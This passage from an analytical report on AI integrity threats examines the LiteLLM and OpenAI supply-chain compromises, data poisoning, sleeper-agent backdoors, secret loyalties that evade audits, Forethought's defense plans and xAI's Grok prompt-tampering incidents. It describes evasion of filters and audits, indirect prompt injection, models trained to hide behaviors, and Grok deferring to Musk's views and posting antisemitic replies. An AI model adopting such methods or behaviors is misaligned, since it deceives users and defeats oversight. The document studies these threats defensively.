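These measures addressed the March attack fairly well, but the next attacker used the company's own release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform where AI agents proposed code changes. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never canceled the master key.

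It still worked on October 10, 136 days later. The attacker used it to enter the agent platform and found an access token there for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents needed permission to propose changes, but the company had given them a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organization. That token gave the attacker control of every repository, and from there the attacker obtained tokens belonging to two engineers.

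The attacker first tried to change the release process through an ordinary-looking proposal, but failed because few people could approve changes to that repository. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off that restriction, which was more likely to be noticed.

Publishing a release normally required one authorized engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers publish one, because it wanted to release fixes more often. The attacker met this requirement alone by starting the release with one engineer's token and approving it with the other's. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax the rule even if the company had not.

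On October 21, at about 11:40 UTC, LiteLLM's pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). A user who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the package came from LiteLLM's pipeline. Staff became aware of the release shortly before 13:00 and had frozen it on PyPI by 13:23. Copies in the company's other public registry stayed up until 14:20, partly because the people with access to it were asleep.

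*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports the cloud security company Wiz's estimate that the package had about 49,000 downloads. That is nearly 480 a minute over 103 minutes, which suggests automated builds more than people downloading it by hand. A single company may account for hundreds of downloads, and some downloads may never have led to an installation, so the figure doesn't show how many users lost credentials.

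There is firmer evidence that the attacker used the stolen credentials. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could reach. Wiz compared this to schemes in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave the owners to pay. As of October 26, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach. Malicious code inside a gateway could in principle also alter the prompts and answers passing through it, but the published reports describe only theft and tools for controlling the infected machines.

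The attackers in the two cases may have been unconnected. A group called TeamPCP claimed the March attack, and Australian police have charged two men they allege are members. Nobody had publicly identified the October attacker when Martin wrote.

### Packages that reached AI developers

OpenAI has disclosed two incidents of its own. The first involved axios, a JavaScript package for sending requests over the internet. On March 31, 2026, attackers hijacked a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions of the package. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026).

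OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) confirms that an automated job in the company's signing process for Mac apps downloaded and ran a compromised version of Axios. The job had access to the certificate that identifies ChatGPT Desktop, the web browser Atlas and two coding tools as genuine OpenAI software. OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the certificate entered the job and when the code ran. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until May 8 to update their apps.

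A thief with the certificate could have signed a fake ChatGPT app that passed for the real one, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) from Axios, a news outlet unrelated to the package. OpenAI found no sign that this had happened. Its best evidence comes from Apple's notarization, the malware check that macOS expects before it will open a new app. OpenAI reviewed every notarization submission made with the certificate and recognized all of them. It also checked its published apps for unauthorized changes and found none.

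The second incident came six weeks later, on May 11, when attackers in a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages, including packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories the two employees could access.

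Those repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on several platforms. The company called its signing keys "impacted" and replaced them, but did not say whether the attackers had copied them. It reported no misuse of the stolen credentials and no malware signed in its name. It also found no evidence of harm to customer data, production systems or published software.

Both statements come from the company whose security failed, although it hired outside investigators each time. Finding no evidence of misuse is also less reassuring for stolen credentials than for altered files, because a thief can wait months before using a key, as happened in the October attack on LiteLLM. Replacing the keys protects against this better than searching for misuse. Both statements cover "our software" without mentioning model weights, and everything they describe happened around app signing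 and employees' computers. The confirmed damage is some stolen credentials and two rounds of forced updates. Fake apps could have followed, but changing a model would have taken further steps, and there is no public sign that anyone took them.

Mini Shai-Hulud also affected the French developer Mistral. According to LiteLLM, which was reassuring its own users, the campaign published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python library that customers use to call Mistral's models. The library runs on customers' machines, so a malicious copy can steal their credentials without altering a model. LiteLLM was unaffected because it had never installed the library and instead sends requests directly to Mistral's service. This approach takes more work to write but means trusting one fewer maintainer.

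### Which defense would have stopped which attack

The companies' own explanations suggest four defenses, and each would have blocked some of these attacks but not others.

| Defense | Failure it addresses | Attack it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | LiteLLM's build and OpenAI's signing job accepted new, tampered versions automatically | The October release, which came from LiteLLM's own pipeline |
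| Delayed updates | Users and build systems installed malicious versions within hours of publication | XZ Utils and SolarWinds, which went unnoticed for weeks or months |
| Short-lived credentials | LiteLLM's publishing token kept working after its theft in March, and its master key worked for 136 days after exposure | An attacker who can start the official release job and receive a fresh credential |
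| Isolated builds | A scanner could reach LiteLLM's publishing token, and outside code ran beside OpenAI's signing certificate | An attacker with the power to change what the release job builds |

Pinning means naming the exact version of a package that a build may use, preferably by its hash, which always identifies the same code. OpenAI attributed the axios incident partly to a "floating tag", a label that can point to different code from one day to the next. In March, pinning protected LiteLLM users who ran its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, because the image listed fixed versions. But a pinned package doesn't receive security fixes automatically, so someone has to keep updating the pins, and an engineer who does so just after a malicious version is released can pin that version.

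A waiting period covers that case. If Heron's build system refused any package less than three days old, it would have skipped both of LiteLLM's malicious releases with days to spare, even on the longer estimate for March. OpenAI's signing job had no minimum package age. OpenAI began adding one across the company after the axios incident, but the two devices hit in May did not yet have the new settings.

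Even if everyone waits before installing new packages, malicious ones can be discovered, because security companies inspect them. Researchers at one of these companies, Aikido Security, found Mini Shai-Hulud. Waiting also delays urgent fixes. A lab can make exceptions for these, provided that a person checks that each fix is real, since an attacker can describe a malicious version as a security fix.

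Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. After March, LiteLLM began moving to PyPI's Trusted Publisher system, in which the index verifies an approved release job and gives it a token that soon expires. If the tampered scanner had copied such a token, the attackers would have had minutes to use it. In November, LiteLLM also stopped signing its releases with a stored key, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. Neither change would stop an attacker who controls the release job, who could use the job to obtain both the token and the signature.

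Isolation keeps a compromised tool away from credentials it doesn't need. LiteLLM's scanner had to read code, but it didn't need access to a publishing token. OpenAI could likewise have built its apps in one job and signed them in another that downloaded nothing from outside. Instead, the company was partly relying on the order of steps within a single job, which was more luck than protection. Separate jobs take longer to set up and maintain, and the signing job still has to check whether the file it receives can be trusted.

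Checking the publisher's identity would not have helped OpenAI because, as the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland points out, the malicious version of axios came from the right publisher's account. Signatures on LiteLLM's releases could have exposed the March packages, which the attackers uploaded without using the company's pipeline, but the signatures gave no warning in October.

None of the four defenses in the table would reliably have prevented the October release, unless the "short-lived" requirement had also covered the forgotten master key. Canceling that key in May would have blocked the attacker's first step. A token that only let the agents propose changes would probably have blocked it too, since the attacker would have found little worth taking on the agents' platform. A pinned version or a three-day wait would still have protected LiteLLM's users.

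A lab in Heron's position has the same problem with its own owner accounts. If one of them can edit the release job, suspend the approval rule and grant itself new permissions, every other control depends on keeping that login secure. The office device that LiteLLM normally used for approvals is a sensible precaution, because a remote attacker can't press its button. But an attacker with an owner's token could remove the approval requirement unless it was enforced by a separate system that the owner's account can't change.

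## Replacing weights and altering training

An intruder with the right stolen credentials could tamper with Heron after training by replacing the approved weights, or earlier by changing the data, filters or training code that produce them. A hash comparison can expose replaced weights but not altered training, because the lab computes the hash after training.

### Swaps and edits after training

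Suppose Heron's testers approve a checkpoint on Monday and record its hash, and on Wednesday an intruder replaces the file with a copy that has had extra training. Any serving machine that checks the hash can refuse to load the copy. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of replacement a model swap attack, and they recommend signed checkpoints and periodic checks on models in service. Checking the hash takes little effort, and nobody has to understand what the new weights do. It fails only if machines skip the check or the intruder can also change the recorded hash.

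During training there is nothing to compare the weights against, because every step changes them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a snapshot at each step, along with the data that went into it, so that an auditor could trace how the weights developed. They expect storage to be a major obstacle. If Heron had 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one snapshot would take 140 gigabytes, and snapshots of 100,000 steps would take 14 petabytes.

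Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits to weights as a lower priority than poisoned data, because zeroed weights and random noise stand out against a lab's saved records. That reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who swaps in a carefully trained substitute. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave several small models a secret loyalty to a politician. In ordinary conversations, their four main models' word-by-word predictions drifted from the originals' by less than 0.006, on a scale where zero means identical predictions. A lab watching error curves would probably have missed such a swap, but a hash check would have revealed it immediately.

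### How much poisoned text a model needs

An outsider can try to poison a model by publishing text for the lab to collect. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would protect large models, since even 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly the same as models and their training data grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and write normally the rest of the time. A hundred documents didn't work, but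 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

The experiment used gibberish partly because researchers can measure it before post-training. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and one added in post-training that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. But they didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at rates the researchers couldn't explain.

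Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviors, such as writing flawed code. The other evidence is mixed. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behavior from poisoned data faster. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, which describes a different kind of attack, reports that the percentage of poisoned data mattered rather than the absolute number.

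Subtler aims seem to take more data. When Lamerton and Roger gave a model a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, it worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. Giving a model a secret loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, and the loyalty appeared in only about 70% of the situations meant to activate it. They added both to finished models, so these numbers can't be converted into a count of web pages, but they are a reason not to apply the figure of 250 to every kind of tampering.

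Anthropic argues that needing fewer documents helps attackers only a little, because their main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a lab's dataset. However, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset, more than 1,000 times the share needed for the 13-billion-parameter models.

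Post-training data is harder for outsiders to reach, because most of it comes from private sources. Banerjee and Aarne think insiders would have a better chance of tampering with it. They could study the lab's filters first, and labs probably vet this data less strictly than text from the web.

### What a 99.9% filter lets through

Heron's engineers would filter the collected text to remove poison before training. To show how accurate the filter would have to be, Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in all. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens in total, are enough to create a backdoor.

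A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text misses one poisoned token in 1,000. To get 287,000 poisoned tokens past it, an attacker would have to insert 287 million. That is 1,000 times as many as without the filter, so the filter is well worth having. But 287 million is only about three in every million tokens in the dataset, and no team can read all 100 trillion to confirm that fewer are poisoned. With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker would need to insert only 29 million.

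The example also assumes that the filter never removes clean text. If it instead wrongly flagged one clean token in 1,000, it would discard 100 billion clean tokens, and poison would make up only about 0.3% of what it flagged. If the flagged passages were of equal length, a reviewer would have to read around 350 for each poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne warn that removing too much clean text also makes the model less capable.

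The assumption about document length matters less. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which raises the limit from 287 million to 420 million but doesn't change the conclusion. More importantly, the imagined model is nearly 400 times the size of the largest one they tested, and the example ignores post-training, which might remove the backdoor.

The weakest assumption is that the filter misses poisoned documents at random. 250,000 documents written for the same purpose would probably resemble one another, so a filter that detected one might catch nearly all of them. Nearly all might get through if the attacker had designed them to pass that filter. A filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform against a deliberate attack.

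Some poisoned text may contain nothing a filter can recognize. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behavior it produced. Banerjee and Aarne, who describe the experiments, know of no technique that detects this kind of data.

An insider could also attack the filter itself, by replacing it with a less accurate version or corrupting the examples it learns from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting samples that a working filter should catch and checking that it does. This would expose a completely broken filter, but probably not one that misses only one kind of text.

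### Sleeper agents and later detection work

If poisoned data gets past the filter, the lab has to find its effects in the trained model. Hubinger and colleagues showed how hard this could be in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They gave models backdoors, including one that made a model write insecure code when a cue suggested that it was in real use. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which researchers search for bad behavior and train the model out of it. In some cases, adversarial training taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer even though the backdoor remained.

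Anthropic reported a more hopeful result three months later, using the same models. Its researchers built probes, simple classifiers that take as input a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Given one prompt that would set off the bad behavior and one that wouldn't, the probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build the probes.

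Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the researchers had inserted the backdoors. When they tried 1,000 random directions in the model's internal activity instead of a designed probe, the best one scored 95.3%, which suggests that these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. A probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it could raise an alarm while Heron was serving customers but wouldn't help testers who didn't know the trigger.

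A Microsoft scanner looks for the trigger before release. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), poisoned models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them and can leak fragments of them. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors gave a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on backdoors that produced varied insecure code, recovering a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

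None of the models in these tests had more than 14 billion parameters. The scanner also needs the weights, so Heron's developer could use it but its customers couldn't. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that triggers are still hard to detect when they vary or depend on a general feature of the text.

Investigators may not need to find the exact trigger, since prompts resembling it would at least tell them where to look. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts related to a hidden behavior. On a public copy of one of the sleeper agents, the method ranked prompts resembling the trigger highest, although none of them set off the backdoor.

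Methods for removing backdoors have also improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more targeted form of adversarial training that made backdoors easier to remove from the tested models, even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* is still good evidence that a lab can't rely on ordinary safety training to clean a poisoned model, but it doesn't show that backdoors are permanent.

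### Audits for hidden objectives and loyalties

A hidden goal is harder to look for than a backdoor with a fixed response, because an auditor may not know what the goal is, when the model acts on it or what it does. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find one. They trained a model to pursue whatever it predicted automated graders would reward, even where the graders were mistaken, and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Lamerton and Roger, summarizing this work, note that asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions.

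To test detection on more than one model, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

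Banerjee and Aarne expect that methods that examine a model's internals will find backdoors that outside testing misses. *AuditBench* only partly supports this. Tools that examined internals helped with some models, but the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, did best with tools that worked from the outside. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the internal evidence.

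The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. With the best tool, it identified more than 80% of behaviors that models had learned from documents describing them. It did much worse when models had learned from demonstrations, especially after the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. A lab can't assume that an attacker would choose the method that is easier to detect.

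Lamerton and Roger studied a narrower target. Their models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, behaved normally unless a user showed extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. In that case, they encouraged the user to act on those views. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, in at most 2.5% of similar ones where the user lacked such views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

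The researchers then audited the models from the outside, giving the auditor more information at each of five levels. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor was told only that models can have secret loyalties, or when it was also told what kind of user would activate the loyalty. Once the auditor was told the politician's name, the best result was 17%, from simply questioning the 7-billion-parameter model. An automated auditor called Petri, which holds longer conversations, couldn't reliably tell the altered models from the originals until it was given all the information. Even then, the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its runs.

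These results are worrying, but the experiment was small. Each technique had 30 attempts per model at each level, and finding nothing in 30 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. The loyalty was also unreliable outside the researchers' own test conversations, so some audits may have failed because the model seldom showed it, which would also make the loyalty less dangerous. A lab auditing its own model could also examine the weights, which Lamerton and Roger's auditors didn't do.

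An auditor could compare how a model treats many politicians in many situations. Testing 50 politicians in 40 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 40,000 conversations, and the list might still omit the politician the model treats differently.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that got the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three that got the highest rating was. They argue that even one correct flag would be enough to start an investigation.

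But the monitor probably missed more than it caught. If 12.5% of conversations were poisoned, a sample of 100 should contain about 12 poisoned ones, but only five received the top rating. These percentages are also far higher than those in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If one document in a million is poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a one in 10,000 chance of including a poisoned one. A lab could afford to have a model read every conversation in a modest post-training dataset, but doing the same for trillions of tokens of web text would cost far more and produce many more false alarms.

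### Forethought's case for three protections together

Hash checks don't reveal poisoned data, filters miss some of it, and audits often fail. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) therefore proposes combining protections and compares three situations a lab might be in.

| | Prevents swaps of widely used models | Audits the trained model | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Forethought's assessment |
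|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gives defenders a strong advantage; the best long-term solution |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not enough in the end; a temporary measure |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No | Probably where frontier companies stood in January 2026 |

Under Plan C, an attacker can train a disloyal copy of Heron privately and put it into service after the audit. This is easier than poisoning, and better auditing wouldn't prevent it, because the auditors never see that copy. If swaps are prevented, the attacker has to tamper with training instead, and the tampering has to survive the audit. A complete record of the training data then makes it hard to slip in unrecorded text, and lets auditors search the data as well as the model's answers. In Marks and colleagues' study, the teams that had the training data succeeded, which supports searching the data.

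Forethought wants researchers to test the combination through contests in which one team plants a hidden behavior and another tries to find it. The defenders settle on their methods, the attackers get increasing access until they win, and then the defenders improve their methods. The note suggests putting about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C, because companies may still be on Plan B if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

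Plan A's weakest point is that a record shows what went into a model but not which parts were harmful. If poisoned data looks innocent even to a judge who knows about the attack, a perfect record of the data won't reveal the attack. The record would still be useful once somebody noticed the model misbehaving. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins this way, though it knew which words to search for.

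Forethought itself raises another difficulty, which is that someone with access to a half-trained model might use it to create innocent-looking data that pushes the model in a chosen direction. The note suggests accepting data generated during training only if the lab has tracked and vetted its origin. That would be a lot of work, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers.

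An attacker who can practice against the lab's filters and audits may learn to pass them, so Forethought suggests restricting who knows the details. But outside experts can't easily judge an audit whose methods are secret, and the insiders who run it would still know those methods.

According to the note, labs will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, partly because advanced AI could help build the recording systems. This is optimistic because one of the models building them might already be compromised, so people or independent tools would have to check its work.

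Forethought presents all this as a rough note and has less confidence in it than usual. It guessed that outside testing could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. That guess now needs qualifying, because four months later Lamerton and Roger's audits missed a narrow one, although a model that schemed for its principal in every conversation would presumably be easier to catch.

### Whether such attacks have already happened

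Banerjee and Aarne state that attacks on AI integrity "are already happening in the wild" and give one example of a poisoned model, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for getting around models' safety rules, placed text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, DeepSeek trained R1 on that text, which then let users bypass the model's safeguards.

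Banerjee and Aarne cite *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post co-written by the person who carried out the attack. Confirming the claim would require showing that R1 learned the text in training and didn't simply read it while answering, since chatbots often search the web and can follow instructions on the pages they find. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so outsiders could test this by running the model offline and checking whether the effect remains. Banerjee and Aarne cite no such test.

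The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports a similar case, in which Pliny got Qwen, a Chinese chatbot, to produce obscene lyrics. Some observers called this poisoned training data, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, said that Pliny's key phrase had led the chatbot's search tool to a page Pliny controlled. He classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach a model through material it reads while working. The distinction matters because such an attack doesn't change the weights, and turning off search would stop this one.

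There is better evidence that people are trying to influence training data on a large scale. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab also saw signs that language models had absorbed some of this material, and thinks the network is almost certainly meant to shape what certain models say. The aim would be to bias models politically rather than to plant a backdoor, and finding text in an archive doesn't establish how much it changed any model's answers.

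There is stronger evidence that sabotage inside companies is already happening than there is for hidden loyalties or backdoors. ByteDance accused an intern of tampering with code, and in 2026 he admitted that he had stopped or stalled a fellow intern's programs. Separately, a Beijing court sentenced an engineer to prison for sabotaging an AI model. Neither case involved a hidden loyalty or backdoor. The public evidence of a successful attack of that kind on a commercial model is mainly Pliny's account of R1.

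## Changing behavior through system prompts and safety filters

Planting a backdoor in Heron's weights takes training data and computing time, but anyone who can edit Heron's system prompt can change its answers with one sentence, and the hash of the weights will still match. The best-known public cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. xAI changed its name after these incidents and is called SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026). Nearly all the evidence about what caused the incidents comes from the company itself.

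### How a small edit changes a whole product

If an engineer adds a line to the system prompt telling Heron to recommend one company's products, every conversation that starts after the servers load the new text will include that line. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI said that a new prompt can quickly alter a chatbot's behavior without a full update (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

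A safety filter can change just as fast. Suppose Heron's filter gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.80. Of 1,000 dangerous requests a day, 900 score above 0.80 and 400 above 0.95. Someone who raises the threshold to 0.95 in a settings file lets through 600 dangerous requests a day instead of 100, without changing the filter program or the model.

Routing rules determine which model, or which version of a model, handles a request. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes two configurations, one that responds directly and one called "Thinking". If Heron also came in two versions and one did worse on safety tests, a new rule could send risky questions to that version without any change to either version.

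Such settings often get lighter review than code, partly because labs want to be able to change them quickly, as OpenAI did when it used a new prompt to curb ChatGPT's flattery. Prompts are also written in ordinary English, so editing one can feel more like revising a help page than changing software. Faulty code often crashes or fails an automated test, but a model will accept almost any sentence in its prompt. It is also hard to predict what a model will do by reading its prompt.

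### Grok in February and May 2025

In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, users on X noticed a new line in the chatbot's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI. Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation. He also said that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved.

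Babuschkin also argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read its prompts. This openness did help users find the line, but only after it had affected answers. Babuschkin's account also implies that one employee could change the prompt for everyone. A two-person rule would have given a colleague the chance to object before the change took effect.

Removing the line may not have brought back the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests that April, Grok still gave softer answers about Musk and Trump and no longer repeated its earlier criticism of them, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other hidden control. Grok also searches the web and X posts, so different search results could explain part of the shift. Babuschkin replied "Good point"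 to a call for openness about such controls.

In the next incident, on May 14, Grok began answering unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog, with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is little evidence. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that the person had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes. The company had already reversed the edit when it posted the statement the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

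xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. As VentureBeat points out, it didn't name anyone or explain how the edit got past review. Without that explanation, outsiders can't judge the new checks. If someone used an emergency override, xAI needed to restrict the override. If engineers could edit the live prompt outside the reviewed files, stricter review of those files would have accomplished nothing.

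Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa, and a journalist asked Grok whether he was responsible. Grok replied that this was doubtful and that a rogue employee was to blame. That reply isn't evidence, because a chatbot can't inspect its maker's login records and may be repeating what people are posting. Grok also produced a text that it presented as its temporary prompt, which included instructions to distrust mainstream narratives. The Decoder suggests that these instructions may explain why Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll the next day. That would be a serious side effect of an edit about another subject, but the explanation relies on Grok's own version of the prompt, which calls for the same caution.

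### Grok in July 2025

On July 7, according to Hansen, xAI itself changed Grok's prompt again. The new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views as long as it could substantiate them. Users soon complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right.

Late one night in 2025, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok's replies on X. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had unexpectedly added outdated instructions. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing one part at a time to see what changed. It blamed three passages, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post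 it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that together they led Grok to match hateful posts earlier in a thread when it should have refused.

This account is plausible, since two of the three passages would look harmless to most reviewers and become dangerous only in a hateful thread. But xAI stated the conclusions of its experiments without giving results that others could check. It also blamed old instructions for the posts, even though they appeared a day after it had deliberately added new instructions on a similar theme. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed because the two came so close together.

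xAI's published prompts don't help much in detecting such changes. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the line about offending people didn't appear in any of them. If xAI's explanation is right, unpublished instructions were shaping Grok's answers less than two months after the company promised to publish all its prompts, and even someone who had read every published version would have had no warning.

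The monitoring team also responded slowly. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and that the update was live for 16 hours, which would put the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. Grok therefore kept running for at least three hours after staff noticed the problem. xAI later removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

Grok 4, xAI's newest model at the time, had a different problem. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI acknowledged the behavior on July 15. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but as an xAI product it should align itself with what xAI or Musk had said.

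Outside evidence is stronger for the behavior than for this explanation. Willison (2025) had already written about Grok 4 limiting searches to Musk's posts, and he linked to the edits xAI made in response. In one, xAI told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another addressed a related fault, in which Grok 4 searched the web for its own surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. These edits don't establish whether the tendency came from training, from the earlier prompt or from both.

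### Which failures an approval rule could prevent

These incidents differ in ways that matter for prevention, and calling them all tampering would hide that. The table's second column follows xAI's account where it gave one, and the third is a judgment about which safeguard would have had the best chance of preventing each incident.

| Incident in 2025 | How it arose | Safeguard most likely to have helped |
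|---|---|---|
| February: sources critical of Musk and Trump | One employee changed the prompt without asking | A required second approver |
| May 14: South Africa | Somebody got around code review | Servers that reject any prompt without a recorded approval |
| July 7: media bias | The company changed its own instructions | Scrutiny from outside the company |
| July 7–8: antisemitic posts | A code update brought in outdated instructions | Tests of the complete prompt in hostile threads |
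| July: searches for Musk's views | The model drew its own conclusion about whose views to follow | Tests with opinion questions before release |

By xAI's account, only the first two were unauthorized. An approval rule can block only changes that the approvers oppose. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies over sexualized images that Grok could create. If the company built "spicy mode" for that purpose, as the suits allege, stricter review of employees' edits would not have prevented the images.

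The company's labels also need some skepticism, because a firm has an obvious reason to blame an embarrassing change on one person's mistake. Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, provides a rare account from outside the company's control. According to Сизов (2026), in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, a Ukrainian summary of the lawsuit Kim filed in June 2026, he alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns and failed to make safety a priority while developing Grok. If true, this would make careless updates more plausible, but it wouldn't identify who edited the prompt in May.

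### What outsiders can learn from a published prompt

When a company publishes its system prompt, outsiders can read the instructions and see when and how they changed, but they can't tell from the file whether the servers are using it. Willison reported that xAI updated its public repository by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would prevent accidental mismatches, but a company could still publish one prompt and use another, so outsiders need other evidence to confirm what a service is running.

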